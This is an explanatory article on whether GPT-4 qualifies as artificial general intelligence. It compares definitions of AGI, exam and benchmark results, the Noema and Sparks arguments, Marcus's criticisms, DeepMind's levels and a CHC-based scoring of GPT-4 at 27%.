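# Whether GPT-4 counts as artificial general intelligence: definitions, exam scores and the arguments from history

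## GPT-4 and the claim that it is AGI

GPT-4 is a large language model, a neural network trained on very large amounts of text to predict the next piece of text. OpenAI, the American company behind the chatbot ChatGPT, released it in March 2023. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, means a machine whose intelligence is not confined to one kind of task. Most people in the field thought AGI was still in the future. After GPT-4 passed a simulated bar exam and many other tests written for humans, some researchers began to argue that AGI had arrived. Elon Musk also claimed that GPT-4 was AGI, in a 2024 lawsuit.

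Whether they were right depends on both what GPT-4 could do and what "AGI" means. There is a fair amount of evidence about GPT-4's abilities, but very little agreement on the definition of AGI.

### What GPT-4 was

OpenAI built the model in two stages, which the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes only in outline. The first was pre-training. A network of this kind takes in text, cut into words and pieces of words called tokens, and gives a probability to every token that might come next. Training then adjusts the network's internal numbers, called weights, so that the token that really came next would get a higher probability another time. Over an enormous body of text, this favours anything that helps with prediction, including spelling, grammar and facts. For example, it is hard to continue "the capital of Latvia is" without knowing some geography. To write, the model picks a likely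 token, adds it to the text and predicts again.

The second stage was reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people judge the model's replies and further training makes it more likely to produce the kind they prefer. OpenAI found that the model did equally well on average on multiple-choice exam questions before and after this stage, so the stage seems to have changed how GPT-4 responds more than what knowledge it has. The company did not disclose the model's size, its hardware or the make-up of its training data, citing competition and safety. Outsiders therefore cannot look up whether a given test question was in the training data.

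GPT-4 did well across a wide range of subjects and languages. MMLU, a benchmark that researchers use to compare systems, consists of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. GPT-4 answered 86.4% of them correctly, compared with 70.0% for its predecessor, GPT-3.5. When OpenAI translated the questions into 26 other languages, GPT-4's score in 24 of them was higher than the best earlier score in English. GPT-4 could also take images as input.

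OpenAI was fairly frank about GPT-4's limits, describing it as "less capable than humans in many real-world scenarios" and not fully reliable. The model made up facts and sometimes made simple reasoning errors that seemed inconsistent with its competence in other areas. One test question concerned an American guitarist and singer, the son of an actor, whose first name is Elvis. GPT-4 chose Presley, but the correct answer is Perkins.

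It also had a limited context window, the amount of text a model can take into account at once. The standard version at launch could handle about 8,000 tokens, or roughly 6,000 English words. GPT-4 did not learn from experience either. Nearly all of its training text dated from before September 2021, and its weights stayed fixed after training. It could use new information from a user for the rest of a conversation, but it did not retain that information for the next one.

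OpenAI removed GPT-4 from ChatGPT at the end of April 2025 and replaced it with a newer model, GPT-4o. Developers could still use GPT-4 through OpenAI's API at that time.

### Where the term came from

The earliest known use of "artificial general intelligence" is in *Nanotechnology and International Security*, a 1997 paper by Mark Gubrud of the University of Maryland about technologies that might upset the military balance. Gubrud meant machines that rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed, that can acquire general knowledge and reason with it, and that could replace human intelligence in more or less any phase of industrial or military operations. A machine could meet one of these criteria and fail another. GPT-4 handled general knowledge rather well, but nobody would have trusted it to run an industrial operation such as a shipyard.

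The term caught on through a later book. Ben Goertzel, in *Who coined the term “AGI”?*, recalls that in about 2002 he and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on AI with broad capabilities "at the human level and beyond". He knew their provisional title, "Real AI", would annoy people, so he emailed friends for something better. Shane Legg, a former employee who later co-founded DeepMind, suggested "Artificial General Intelligence". The book came out under that title in the mid-2000s, and Goertzel then spread the term. He learned of Gubrud's paper only some years later.

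The inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil already used a rival term, "strong AI", for much the same thing. Goertzel objected to it because the philosopher John Searle had attached it to a different question, whether a machine that behaves as if it had a mind really has one. He also objected that its natural opposite, "weak AI", seemed a rude name for Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov.

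AGI is usually contrasted with "narrow AI", meaning a system built or trained for one task or a fixed set of tasks. Deep Blue is the standard example. In Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?*, Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, says the term "AGI" appealed to researchers who thought their colleagues had become too absorbed in games and other single tasks and had lost sight of the field's original goal. Joanna Bryson, who was working in AI at the time, remembers "AGI" as a pejorative term that separated people doing the real work from those wasting their time, even though some of the "narrow" work later helped advance the field.

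This history partly supports the claim that GPT-4 is AGI. If "general" only means the opposite of "narrow", there is a good case that GPT-4 qualifies, since a single model wrote code, translated and answered biology questions, and OpenAI did not build it for any one of these tasks. But the book that launched the term was about *human-level* breadth and beyond, which is a much higher standard. Goertzel distinguishes how general an intelligence is from how much of it there is, and he concedes that no real intelligence will ever be totally general.

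### Who says yes and who says no

Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig made the claim most plainly, arguing in a 2023 essay for the magazine *Noema* that the leading language models of the time were already AGI. A Microsoft group with early access to GPT-4 was more guarded and wrote of "sparks" of AGI. More recently, after discussion had moved on to GPT-4's successors, four professors of philosophy, linguistics and data science at the University of California San Diego addressed the question in an invited comment in *Nature*. According to Erika Johnson, writing for the university, they argue that the future Alan Turing imagined is here.

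People who deny that GPT-4 is AGI do so for different reasons. Scientific American's *Building Intelligent Machines Helps Us Learn How Our Brain Works* grants that language models have solved language and can do more than most researchers expected. But it objects that their knowledge is frozen after training, so they cannot go through college and fail what Goertzel calls the "robot college student test." Alison Gopnik, a psychologist at the University of California, Berkeley, told Scientific American that "there's no such thing as general intelligence, artificial or natural," because different problems need different abilities, some of which interfere with each other. On her view, neither GPT-4 nor any person has general intelligence.

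Sceptics can also point to a survey published in March 2025 with a report on the future of AI research by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society. Of the 475 respondents, 67% worked mainly in academia and 19% in corporate research. Among those who answered the question about AGI, 76% said that "scaling up current AI approaches" (roughly, using the same methods with more data and computing power) was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to yield it.

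Live Science's *Current AI models a 'dead end' for human-level intelligence, scientists agree* reports that the researchers were judging the scaling of large language models, which is narrower than what AAAI asked about. Frank Landymore's article for Futurism, *Majority of AI Researchers Say Tech Industry Is Pouring Billions*, kept the broader phrase. The articles also differ on what AGI is. Landymore defines it as a general-purpose AI that matches or surpasses human cognition, while Live Science describes a system that can *learn* as well as humans do or better. Someone could easily think GPT-4 is close to meeting the first definition and far from meeting the second.

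It is also unclear how many people answered the question behind the 76% figure, because respondents to the AAAI survey chose which topics to answer. Just over 55% answered the questions on reasoning and 31% answered those on robots and other AI with a physical body, so the AGI figure may be based on far fewer than 475 people.

The survey is at best indirect evidence about GPT-4, because it was about what current methods would lead to, not whether any existing model already qualified. Still, a respondent who thought GPT-4 was AGI would have found it odd to answer "unlikely", so the result suggests that this was a minority view among AI researchers in early 2025. It should not be given more weight than that. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the forecasting literature, finds that experts give substantially different answers when the same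 question is framed differently. Their answers also change quickly. In a 2022 survey, the median researcher gave even odds of high-level machine intelligence by 2060, and in a similar survey a year later the date was 2047.

### Criterion, threshold and evidence

In March 2026, remarks about AGI by Jensen Huang, the head of the chip maker Nvidia, revived the argument, and Fortune (2026) called the term "stubbornly amorphous". Some computer scientists avoid the term because it is so vague. Others suspect that companies like it because they can easily claim great progress towards a goal that nobody has clearly defined.

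Anyone who says that GPT-4 is AGI, or that it is not, needs three things. The first is a *criterion*, an account of what AGI is, such as breadth, the ability to learn new things, or the ability to do people's jobs. The second is a *threshold*, because all of these come in degrees. If AGI is the ability to do many different tasks, the threshold specifies how many, and whether the system must do them as well as a beginner, an average adult or a specialist. The third is *evidence* about what GPT-4 did.

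GPT-4 scored 86.4% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. This is respectable evidence, but it bears on AGI only if the criterion for AGI has something to do with answering such questions, and it supports the claim only if 86.4% is enough. Someone who thinks AGI must learn from experience can accept that score, or even a score of 100%, without concluding that GPT-4 is AGI.

The parts of the claim also call for different kinds of argument. More testing can correct a mistake about the evidence, but it can't show that breadth is the right criterion and learning the wrong one. Choosing a criterion means choosing what to use the word "AGI" for, and one can only argue that the choice fits past usage or picks out something worth caring about. Thresholds are partly arbitrary, like the age of adulthood, though some are more reasonable than others.

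### Banning the word

This suggests that the whole dispute may be about a word. The philosopher David Chalmers describes a test for this, the method of elimination, in *Verbal Disputes* (2011). Roughly, a dispute over a sentence is verbal when it arises entirely because the two sides disagree about what some expression in the sentence means. In the test, both sides stop using the expression and look for a sentence they still disagree about that was part of the original dispute. If they find one, at least part of the dispute was about more than words. Otherwise, it was probably verbal.

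Chalmers tries this on two cases. People arguing over whether O. J. Simpson was a murderer will still disagree about whether he attacked his ex-wife with a knife, even if they can't use the word "murderer". But if people arguing over Pluto can't use the word "planet", it is hard to find anything they still disagree about, apart from how astronomers ought to use words.

Suppose Ana says GPT-4 is AGI and Ben says it is not, and then both have to explain what they mean without using "AGI", "general intelligence" or other near-synonyms. Ana says she meant that GPT-4 can respond sensibly to almost any question people type in, and Ben agrees. Ben says he meant that if a user corrects a mistake today, the model will make it again tomorrow, because nothing in the conversation changes its weights. Ana agrees. If they continue this way and never find a claim they disagree on, they believed the same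 things about GPT-4 all along.

But suppose Ana also says that GPT-4 could solve a kind of puzzle unlike anything in its training text if given a few examples, while Ben thinks it could solve only puzzles that resemble ones in that text. They still disagree without using the banned word, and an experiment could show that one of them is wrong. Their dispute was then only partly about the word's meaning, which is probably the most common case with GPT-4.

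Chalmers suggests answering questions like "what is X?" by using subscripts to separate the word's meanings. For example, AGI₁ could mean a machine with broad competence, and AGI₂ one that also learns from experience. People who disagree about whether GPT-4 is AGI can then agree that it is AGI₁ but not AGI₂, and ask a more useful question, such as whether replacing an office worker would require AGI₂ or only AGI₁.

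The method may not work for some words, because they express ideas so basic that the disagreement can't be stated without them. Chalmers's example is "good" in a language with no other moral terms. "AGI" is unlikely to be such a word, since many people have defined it in other words. "Understanding" might be a better candidate, and if Ben says that GPT-4 lacks understanding, his claim will be harder to restate without the word. Another reason for caution is that calling a dispute merely verbal accuses careful people of arguing about nothing. *(Mere) Verbalness and Substantivity Revisited* points out that, in philosophy at least, this accusation carries a heavy burden of proof.

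Sometimes the word itself matters. Chalmers gives laws and contracts as examples, where what counts as "murder" or "marriage" may in some sense be a verbal question and still change people's lives. A judge who has to apply an agreement containing the term "AGI" can't drop it the way Ana and Ben can.

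## General as opposed to narrow intelligence

The easiest definition for GPT-4 to meet treats "general" as the opposite of "narrow". On this definition, a machine is AGI if it can do almost any kind of task, even if it does many only moderately well. People can be generalists without being experts at anything, and perhaps machines can too.

In their October 2023 *Noema* essay, *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here*, Agüera y Arcas and Norvig defend a definition of this kind. They discuss the leading language models as a group: Google's Bard, Meta's LLaMA, Anthropic's Claude, and ChatGPT, which by then ran on GPT-4 for paying users.

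### The argument of the *Noema* essay

A narrow system does only the tasks its designers chose for it. MYCIN, a Stanford program from the 1970s, only diagnosed bacterial infections and recommended treatments, and Deep Blue only played chess. Later neural networks succeeded at tasks that earlier programs had failed at, such as recognising objects in photographs, but engineers still picked the task and trained the network to do it. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig consider a model narrow even if it does fifty tasks, provided that its designers chose all fifty in advance and trained it on each.

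Next comes a factual claim, that large language models perform competently on tasks nobody trained them for. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig count five ways in which the models are general:

- topics, because the training text covers anything people have written about online
- tasks, such as answering questions, summarising, translating, explaining and making decisions
- modalities, meaning kinds of input and output such as text, images and sound
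- languages, including translation between pairs of languages for which the training data contains no example translations
- instructability, the ability to take on a new task from a description or a few examples

GPT-4 did well on most of this list. It was weakest on modalities, since it accepted images but replied only in text. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig say that such models can "in principle" handle any known sense or kind of movement, but GPT-4 could not process sound or control movement.

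Finally, Agüera y Arcas and Norvig argue that a model can be general despite its flaws. They admit that the models invent court cases and get simple sums wrong, but people have flaws too, and a machine with none would be a superintelligence, which they regard as a different project. They conclude that the most important parts of AGI already exist and that later models will improve on them, much as later computers improved on the ENIAC of 1945.

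Agüera y Arcas and Norvig say that general intelligence is continuous and calls for a scorecard with many dimensions rather than a single yes or no, but they also say there is a "meaningful discontinuity" between narrow and general systems. The most likely way to reconcile these claims is that systems differ by degree in how well they do a task, but in kind in how they take on a new one. A narrow system needs engineers, a fresh set of labelled examples and another round of training, whereas GPT-4 needs a sentence or two from a user. If this reading is right, the argument depends mostly on instructability.

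### In-context learning

This ability is called in-context learning, which means doing a new task from instructions or examples in the prompt, without further training. Suppose a shop manager pastes three customer complaints into GPT-4, labels them "delivery", "refund" and "delivery", and adds a fourth with no label. The model predicts what text comes next, and the most likely continuation is the right label for the fourth complaint. The examples influence this prediction as part of the prompt, without changing the model's weights.

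Researchers call this few-shot learning. In zero-shot learning, the user describes the task without giving examples. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig, for instance, define "equiantonyms" as pairs of opposites with the same number of letters, and ask a model for some.

Sébastien Bubeck, who led a Microsoft study of an early version of GPT-4, gives a more practical example in a 2023 interview on Microsoft Research's podcast *AI Frontiers*. A user could invent an API, a set of commands through which one program uses another, and describe it in plain English. GPT-4 could then use the new commands to solve problems, but the user would have to explain them again the next day.

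Agüera y Arcas and Norvig think in-context learning extends a model's range from the tasks in its training text to any task a person can describe. There is some evidence for the weaker claim that models can do certain tasks that were not in their training text. *Large language models aren't people* (Heaven, 2023) reports that Taylor Webb, a psychologist at the University of California, Los Angeles, tested GPT-3, an older model, on reasoning by analogy. Webb converted IQ puzzles about patterns of shapes into sequences of numbers so that they would not appear in any training data. GPT-3 did better than a group of undergraduates on some of the study's tests.

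GPT-3 failed badly on another test, which children find easy. Webb's team described some objects, including a cardboard tube, and asked how to use them to move gumballs from one bowl to another. GPT-3 mostly proposed elaborate procedures that made no mechanical sense. So it could do some tasks that it had almost certainly never seen, but it could fail at others even when they were described clearly.

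Instructability was a standard for generality decades before GPT-4. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues, 2025) lists eight senses of "generality" in the machine learning literature. One of them, from a 1965 paper by Allen Newell and George Ernst, is the ability to accept problems stated in a general language. Others include the variety of tasks, the variety of data, and whether a system can deal with material it did not see in training. GPT-4 is clearly general in the 1965 sense. It is much harder to say whether GPT-4 can deal with material it did not see in training, because OpenAI has not disclosed the training data.

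### Four machines

A calculator can do more sums than anyone could list, and far more reliably than GPT-4, but it is narrow because nobody can tell it to do anything else. A chess program is narrow for the same reason. Baum and Villasenor (2023) point out in *How close are we to AI that surpasses human intelligence?* that it can't write an essay on the causes of World War I.

If a company trained a network to translate, summarise and sort complaints, the network would be broader than a chess program but still couldn't write a wedding speech. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig call such multitask models narrow because they stay within "the confines of tasks envisioned by the engineers".

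Engineers' expectations are an odd way to separate general models from narrow ones. OpenAI's engineers surely expected people to ask GPT-4 for translations and summaries, and their expectations aren't a feature of the model anyway. A better reason for calling the multitask model narrow is that its users can't add a fourth task unless the company trains it again.

GPT-4 meets this definition because its users constantly give it new tasks, but GPT-3 and LLaMA meet it too. People who adopt the definition should therefore say that AGI arrived before GPT-4. They also have little use for GPT-4's exam results, because a model could fail the bar exam and still be general in this sense. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig themselves put little weight on exams.

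Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of language models, asked in Communications of the ACM why, if GPT-4 is an early form of AGI, a calculator, Siri or Eliza is not. Eliza was a 1960s chatbot that built its replies by slotting the user's own words into ready-made sentences. It would respond to a remark on any topic, but it could not do anything a user asked. If responding were enough, Eliza would be AGI, so even the most permissive definition needs some minimum level of competence. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig use the word "competently" without saying how competent a system must be, and much of the argument with Marcus is about where that minimum lies.

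### The "Sparks" paper

Six months before the *Noema* essay, Bubeck and his colleagues at Microsoft had made a more cautious claim in the 155-page paper *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence*. They wrote that GPT-4 could reasonably be seen as an early but "still incomplete" form of AGI. Microsoft was not neutral, as it had invested $13 billion in OpenAI.

The paper took its definition of intelligence from a 1994 statement signed by 52 experts, which Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter quote in *Universal Intelligence* (2007). The psychologist Linda Gottfredson wrote the definition (Bjarnason, *Linda Gottfredson*, 2023). The statement describes intelligence as a very general mental capability that includes reasoning, planning, solving problems, thinking abstractly, understanding complex ideas, learning quickly and learning from experience.

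The choice was awkward because the statement appeared in the *Wall Street Journal* in defence of *The Bell Curve*, a book about IQ. It supported the claim that average IQ differences between racial groups may be partly genetic, which mainstream science now regards as discredited. That does not make the list of abilities a bad one. But "general" also has a special meaning in IQ research, where "general intelligence", or *g*, is whatever explains why people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others. This concept concerns how people differ from one another, and it isn't obvious how to apply it to a single machine. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) remarks that AI researchers have argued about general intelligence largely without reference to this research.

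Baum and Villasenor report that the paper defined AGI as requiring broad abilities, including reasoning, planning and learning from experience, all at or above human level. GPT-4 did not meet this definition, as Bubeck said in the podcast. His interviewer distinguished "lowercase" AGI, a more general kind of intelligence, from the "uppercase" AGI that the field has long pursued. Bubeck thought GPT-4 had lowercase AGI but still needed memory between sessions and the ability to learn new concepts easily to qualify as uppercase AGI. His view was close to that of Agüera y Arcas and Norvig, but he did not think breadth was enough for uppercase AGI.

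Bubeck also argued that general intelligence need not cope with every possible environment, since people can't. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) objects that definitions of AGI modelled on human abilities are not general. This is true if "general" means "universal", but nothing that exists is general in that sense. The word ordinarily has a looser meaning, as in "general store", which describes a shop that sells many kinds of goods but not everything.

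### What the Microsoft team tested

The team tested GPT-4 on unusual tasks. Bubeck asked it to draw a unicorn in TikZ, a language for producing diagrams in mathematical papers. The result was crude but recognisable, and he was fairly sure that nobody had put a TikZ unicorn online for it to copy. The team then changed the code heavily, removed the horn and asked GPT-4 to put it back. Eisenstein, in *A test of artificial intelligence*, reports that it did, and that Bubeck saw this as "undeniable evidence" of reasoning. It is at least decent evidence against copying, because the altered code was new and GPT-4 had to work out which shape was the head.

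In another test, about the physical world, the researchers asked GPT-4 for a stable way to stack a laptop, a book, a bottle, a nail and nine eggs. According to Khaleej Times' *Microsoft says new AI shows signs of human reasoning*, a reprint of a New York Times article, GPT-4 suggested putting the eggs on the book in three rows, with space between them, and laying the laptop on top as a flat platform for the rest. GPT-4 also wrote a rhyming proof that there are infinitely many prime numbers.

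The team also found failures. GPT-4 couldn't solve a Sudoku. Bubeck also describes giving it a short arithmetic problem and asking which single digit to change to alter the answer in a certain way. A person would try the digits one at a time. GPT-4 named a digit more or less at random and, when it was wrong, made more mistakes in justifying its choice. Bubeck took this as a sign that it could not plan ahead.

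"Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence" says in its introduction that its approach is subjective and informal, and that it may not meet the standards of scientific evaluation. Maarten Sap of Carnegie Mellon University pointed this out, and thought the paper was closer to public relations than to research.

More seriously, nobody outside the team could check the results. The team had used an early version of GPT-4, from before OpenAI trained it to avoid hate speech and other unwanted output, and Microsoft said that the public version was less powerful. Melanie Mitchell told Eisenstein that the experiments were "not reproducible". Marcus complained that scientists had no access to the training data, which they needed to test the paper's main claim.

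Mitchell then gave GPT-4 a stacking problem of her own, with a marshmallow, a toothpick, a glass of water and a bowl of pudding. According to Heaven, GPT-4's answer was to stand the toothpick in the pudding, put the marshmallow on the toothpick, and balance the full glass of water on the marshmallow. The answer included a warning that the stack might not be very stable.

Mitchell (2023), in *How do we know how smart AI systems are?*, uses this result to make the point that when a person answers a question correctly, we assume they could also answer a very similar one, but this assumption often fails for language models. This matters a great deal for the claim that GPT-4 is general, because that claim is about *kinds* of task. GPT-4 solved the stacking problem with the eggs and the laptop, but its answer to the one with the marshmallow shows that it could not dependably solve stacking problems.

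Mitchell's result is also limited, because it is a single failure and she presumably used the public version of GPT-4, so the stronger one might have done better. Measuring how good GPT-4 was at stacking would require giving one fixed version many such problems and counting the sensible answers. Mitchell recommends roughly this kind of testing, with several variations of each question, and says AI researchers rarely do it.

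### Marcus's reply

In *Reports of the birth of AGI are greatly exaggerated* (2023), Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis accused Agüera y Arcas and Norvig of "an epic act of goal-post shifting" in their *Noema* essay. Marcus had earlier worked out a definition of AGI in consultation with Goertzel and Legg, who had popularized the term. It required intelligence that is flexible and general, "with resourcefulness and reliability comparable to (or beyond) human ...". Marcus and Davis said that current models failed this definition, mainly on reliability, because they could not count, multiply five-digit numbers or consistently follow the rules of chess, and they made things up. They also reported that Legg, when asked about the essay, agreed that it had lowered the bar.

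This is right about the history of the term, since Gubrud and Goertzel both had a much higher standard in mind. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig appeal instead to the "everyday meanings" of the words "general" and "intelligence". That is a reasonable way to introduce a definition, but it doesn't show that other people had been using that definition.

Some of the reply's other arguments are weaker. Marcus and Davis observe that technology often turns out to have uses its makers did not plan. Graphics chips were developed for video games and are now used to train neural networks, and nobody calls them AGI. But before a chip can be used for a new task, somebody has to work out how to do the task and write a program for it, whereas a GPT-4 user can often just describe what they want. Marcus and Davis also say that if language models were AGI, everybody would use them for everything. This would follow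 only if AGI had to be the best tool for every task, which the permissive definition doesn't require.

The list of failures is also poor evidence that language models can *never* do something. *Gary Marcus now saying AI can't do things it can already do*, a post on the forum LessWrong, recounts that Marcus published problems that GPT-2 got wrong, and GPT-3 then solved most of them. He published a new list for GPT-3, and GPT-4 solved most of those. A failure is still good evidence about the model that failed, which matters here because the question is whether GPT-4 itself was AGI.

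Marcus and Davis are more convincing when they attack particular sentences. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig wrote that the models could competently perform "pretty much any information task" that people can do, if the task can be posed and answered in words and performance on it can be measured. Marcus and Davis reply that the models could not read and understand a full-length book. This was true of the standard GPT-4, which could take in only about 6,000 words at a time.

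Critics also object to Agüera y Arcas and Norvig's phrase "the most important parts" of AGI. Marcus and Davis say that nobody can know which parts are most important until someone has built AGI, and they suspect that planning and keeping track of the state of the world are among those still missing. *Unsocial Intelligence* (Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart, 2024) argues that to say the models have the most important parts is to rank translating and writing code above arithmetic and sticking to the facts, without giving a reason. Both objections seem right, but Agüera y Arcas and Norvig could drop the phrase and still claim that GPT-4 is general in kind.

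GPT-4 could take on a very wide range of tasks when someone described them, but it was noticeably less reliable than a person. Both sides can accept this, so much of the dispute was about whether "AGI" means a machine with that range or one that is also about as reliable as a person.

The two sides also disagreed about how much GPT-4 could do that was really new and how often it would succeed, which are questions for experiment. They disagreed about what was still missing, too. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig thought the models already had the key property, generality, and that later ones would improve on them, while Marcus and Davis thought AGI probably still required several new ideas. In December 2025, Marcus still described AGI as something yet to come, according to Axios' *Gary Marcus says LLMs are a "dress rehearsal" for AGI* (2025).

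## Human level: which humans, and how much of what they can do

Agüera y Arcas and Norvig asked only that a machine be competent. Most other definitions compare it with people. Marcus's, for example, requires reliability comparable to a human's, and Legg and Goertzel described AGI as a machine that can do the cognitive tasks that people can typically do. Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), who include Legg, point out in the Google DeepMind paper *Position* that this description does not specify which tasks or which people.

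### An average adult, an expert or everybody at once

"Human level" could refer to an average adult, an expert in one field, or a composite of all the world's experts. An average adult can't read an X-ray, draft a will or translate from Latvian. A radiologist can read the X-ray but probably can't do the other two. The composite could do all three, but no such person has ever lived. How GPT-4 compares depends heavily on which standard is used. It knew more about most school and university subjects than an average adult does, but it was far less dependable than a good radiologist at reading X-rays. Even the average adult beat it at some things, such as remembering a conversation from the day before.

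*Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* (Chen, Belkin and colleagues, 2026), a *Nature* comment by four San Diego professors, emphasizes this ambiguity as part of its case that the answer is yes. The ambiguity matters because the composite is a strange standard. If general intelligence requires the skills of every expert, then no human has it, although people are the only agreed example of it.

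Some people set the bar for AGI very high. One definition in a table that Blili-Hamelin and colleagues compiled requires an AI to perform all human cognitive skills "better than the smartest humans", which most researchers would call superintelligence.

Marcus's own test for his definition is more modest than it looks. He proposed five tasks and asked that a single system succeed at three or more:

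- understanding a film
- understanding a novel
- cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen
- writing a 10,000-line program without bugs
- turning a mathematical proof written in ordinary language into symbols

Very few people can do the last two tasks, but an ordinary adult can pass by doing the first three. GPT-4 could not watch a film or cook, and the standard version could not take in a whole novel at once, so it could not have done three of the five.

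### DeepMind's levels

"Levels of AGI," by Morris and colleagues, proposes replacing the yes-or-no question with a scale, much like the levels engineers use for self-driving cars. The scale has two axes. *Performance* is how well a system does a task compared with people, and *generality* is the range of tasks on which it reaches that level.

| Level | Performance | Narrow example | General example |
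|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | none | calculator | people doing small jobs through Amazon Mechanical Turk |
| 1: Emerging | equal to an unskilled human or somewhat better | simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2, Gemini |
| 2: Competent | at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa | none yet |
| 3: Expert | at least the 90th percentile of skilled adults | Grammarly | none yet |
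| 4: Exceptional | at least the 99th percentile of skilled adults | Deep Blue | none yet |
| 5: Superhuman | better than all humans | AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins | none yet |

A general system is rated at the level it reaches on *most* cognitive tasks. In September 2023 Morris and colleagues judged that the leading chatbots were already competent at some tasks, including short essays and simple programming, but still at level 1 on most others, such as mathematics and getting facts right. They therefore rated the chatbots "Emerging AGI" overall. Their table does not list GPT-4 separately from ChatGPT, but they name it among the models that Agüera y Arcas and Norvig had called AGI, and they place that pair's definition at level 1 as well.

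Both sides can quote this rating, because its label contains the word "AGI" but Morris and colleagues think that level 2, "Competent AGI", best matches most earlier ideas of AGI, and that no public system had reached it. They put OpenAI's definition, which is about economically valuable work, at level 4. In reply to the *Noema* essay, they argue that AGI requires performance as well as breadth, and that a model which writes code or does maths without being reliably correct doesn't yet perform well enough.

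Morris and colleagues based the rating on judgement rather than measurement. They call their placements approximate and propose no benchmark. They do not say which tasks count, or what share of them a system must master, except that the share is probably very high but below 100%. They also write that to show a system is *not* AGI at a given level, one only has to find tasks that people can typically do and the system can't. Read strictly, that rule would let a few gaps disqualify a system, which fits badly with a pass mark below 100%. How strictly the rule is read matters a great deal for GPT-4, because it had a few gaps that almost no person has.

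The choice of "skilled adults" also reintroduces the composite. Morris and colleagues compare a machine's English writing only with that of people who are literate and fluent in English, which is sensible for a single task. But if the list of tasks included Latvian translation, tax returns, chess and several hundred other skills, a machine at the 50th percentile of skilled people on most of them could do more than any individual can, and no human would reach the "Competent" level. Whether this happens depends on the list of tasks, which doesn't exist yet.

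Another complaint is that the table has only two columns for generality, "narrow" and "general", although Morris and colleagues define generality as breadth, which comes in degrees. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), Kasirzadeh and Gabriel made this criticism in 2025 and proposed five levels of generality instead.

DeepMind returned to the problem in March 2026 with a framework that deals with some of this. Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, divide cognition into ten faculties:

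- eight basic ones, which are perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowing and controlling one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning
- two that combine the others, which are problem solving and social cognition

They also make it clearer which people to compare the machine with. The comparison group is a representative sample of adults who have at least finished secondary school and who do the same tasks as the machine under the same conditions. The result is a profile of ten percentages, each showing the share of the sample the machine outperformed, with no overall score. On this view, a system below the median on even one faculty has a significant weakness.

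Burnell and colleagues illustrate the method with three invented systems and rate no real one. GPT-4 would almost certainly have fallen below the median on learning and on memory over time, since its weights did not change after training. Its level on the other faculties is harder to guess, partly because good tests are missing. DeepMind ran a public contest in March and April 2026 to find tests for five of the faculties: learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions and social cognition, as @IT's *AGIはどうすれば実現するのか？* (2026) reported.

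### A definition borrowed from intelligence tests

The only well-known definition that comes with a score for GPT-4 is in *A Definition of AGI* (2025), by Hendrycks, Song and colleagues. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, and the 32 other authors include the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio and Marcus. The paper defines AGI as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. This means abilities that educated individuals often have, and the paper explicitly rejects a composite of everything educated people know between them.

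To turn this into tests, they use the Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory, which underlies most modern IQ tests. Psychologists arrived at it by giving large groups of people many different tests and using a statistical method called factor analysis to find clusters of tests whose scores correlate. People who can define a lot of words also tend to know a lot of facts, for example, which suggests one ability lies behind both. About a century of this work produced a model with three layers, which *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) describes as general intelligence, or *g*, at the top, broad abilities such as reasoning and visual processing in the middle, and more than 80 narrow abilities at the bottom.

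Hendrycks and colleagues took ten abilities from the middle layer and weighted each at 10%. They left out touch and bodily movement because they wanted to measure a machine's mind, not its sensors or limbs. Each ability breaks down into narrower ones with their own tests. A machine that passes every test scores 100%, which they equate with AGI.

### How GPT-4 got 27%

GPT-4's 27% and GPT-5's 57% are made up as follows. Each ability is worth ten points.

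| Ability | GPT-4 | GPT-5 | Where GPT-4 won and lost its points |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 | full marks except for current affairs and popular culture |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 | full marks for writing; lost points on spelling out words, long documents and proofreading |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 | full marks for arithmetic, half for algebra and probability, none for geometry or calculus |
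| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 | none for deduction, induction, planning, adapting to changed rules or working out what others believe |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 | full marks for text, none for sounds or images |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 | kept nothing from one session to the next |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 | produced ideas and words quickly, but made up facts |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 | none |
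| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 | none |
| Speed | 3 | 3 | fast at reading, writing and sums; none for seven other tests |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** | |

GPT-4 earns 18 of its 27 points in the first three rows, which cover roughly what schools teach. The suggested tests for science, social science and history are Advanced Placement exams, American exams that let school pupils earn university credit. Those subjects are together worth only six of the hundred points, so even perfect results in them would barely change the total.

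Most people would find the memory tests easy. In one, the machine reads a 3,000-word story and answers questions about its plot after 48 hours' worth of other experiences. In others, it must recall a phone number or keep using the Oxford comma because the user asked for it a week ago. All of them take place in a new session, so GPT-4 could not pass any. To earn the four points for avoiding made-up facts, a model must give false answers to less than 5% of a set of short factual questions. One sample question is about Napoleon's strategy in a South African campaign that never took place. GPT-5 failed this part too.

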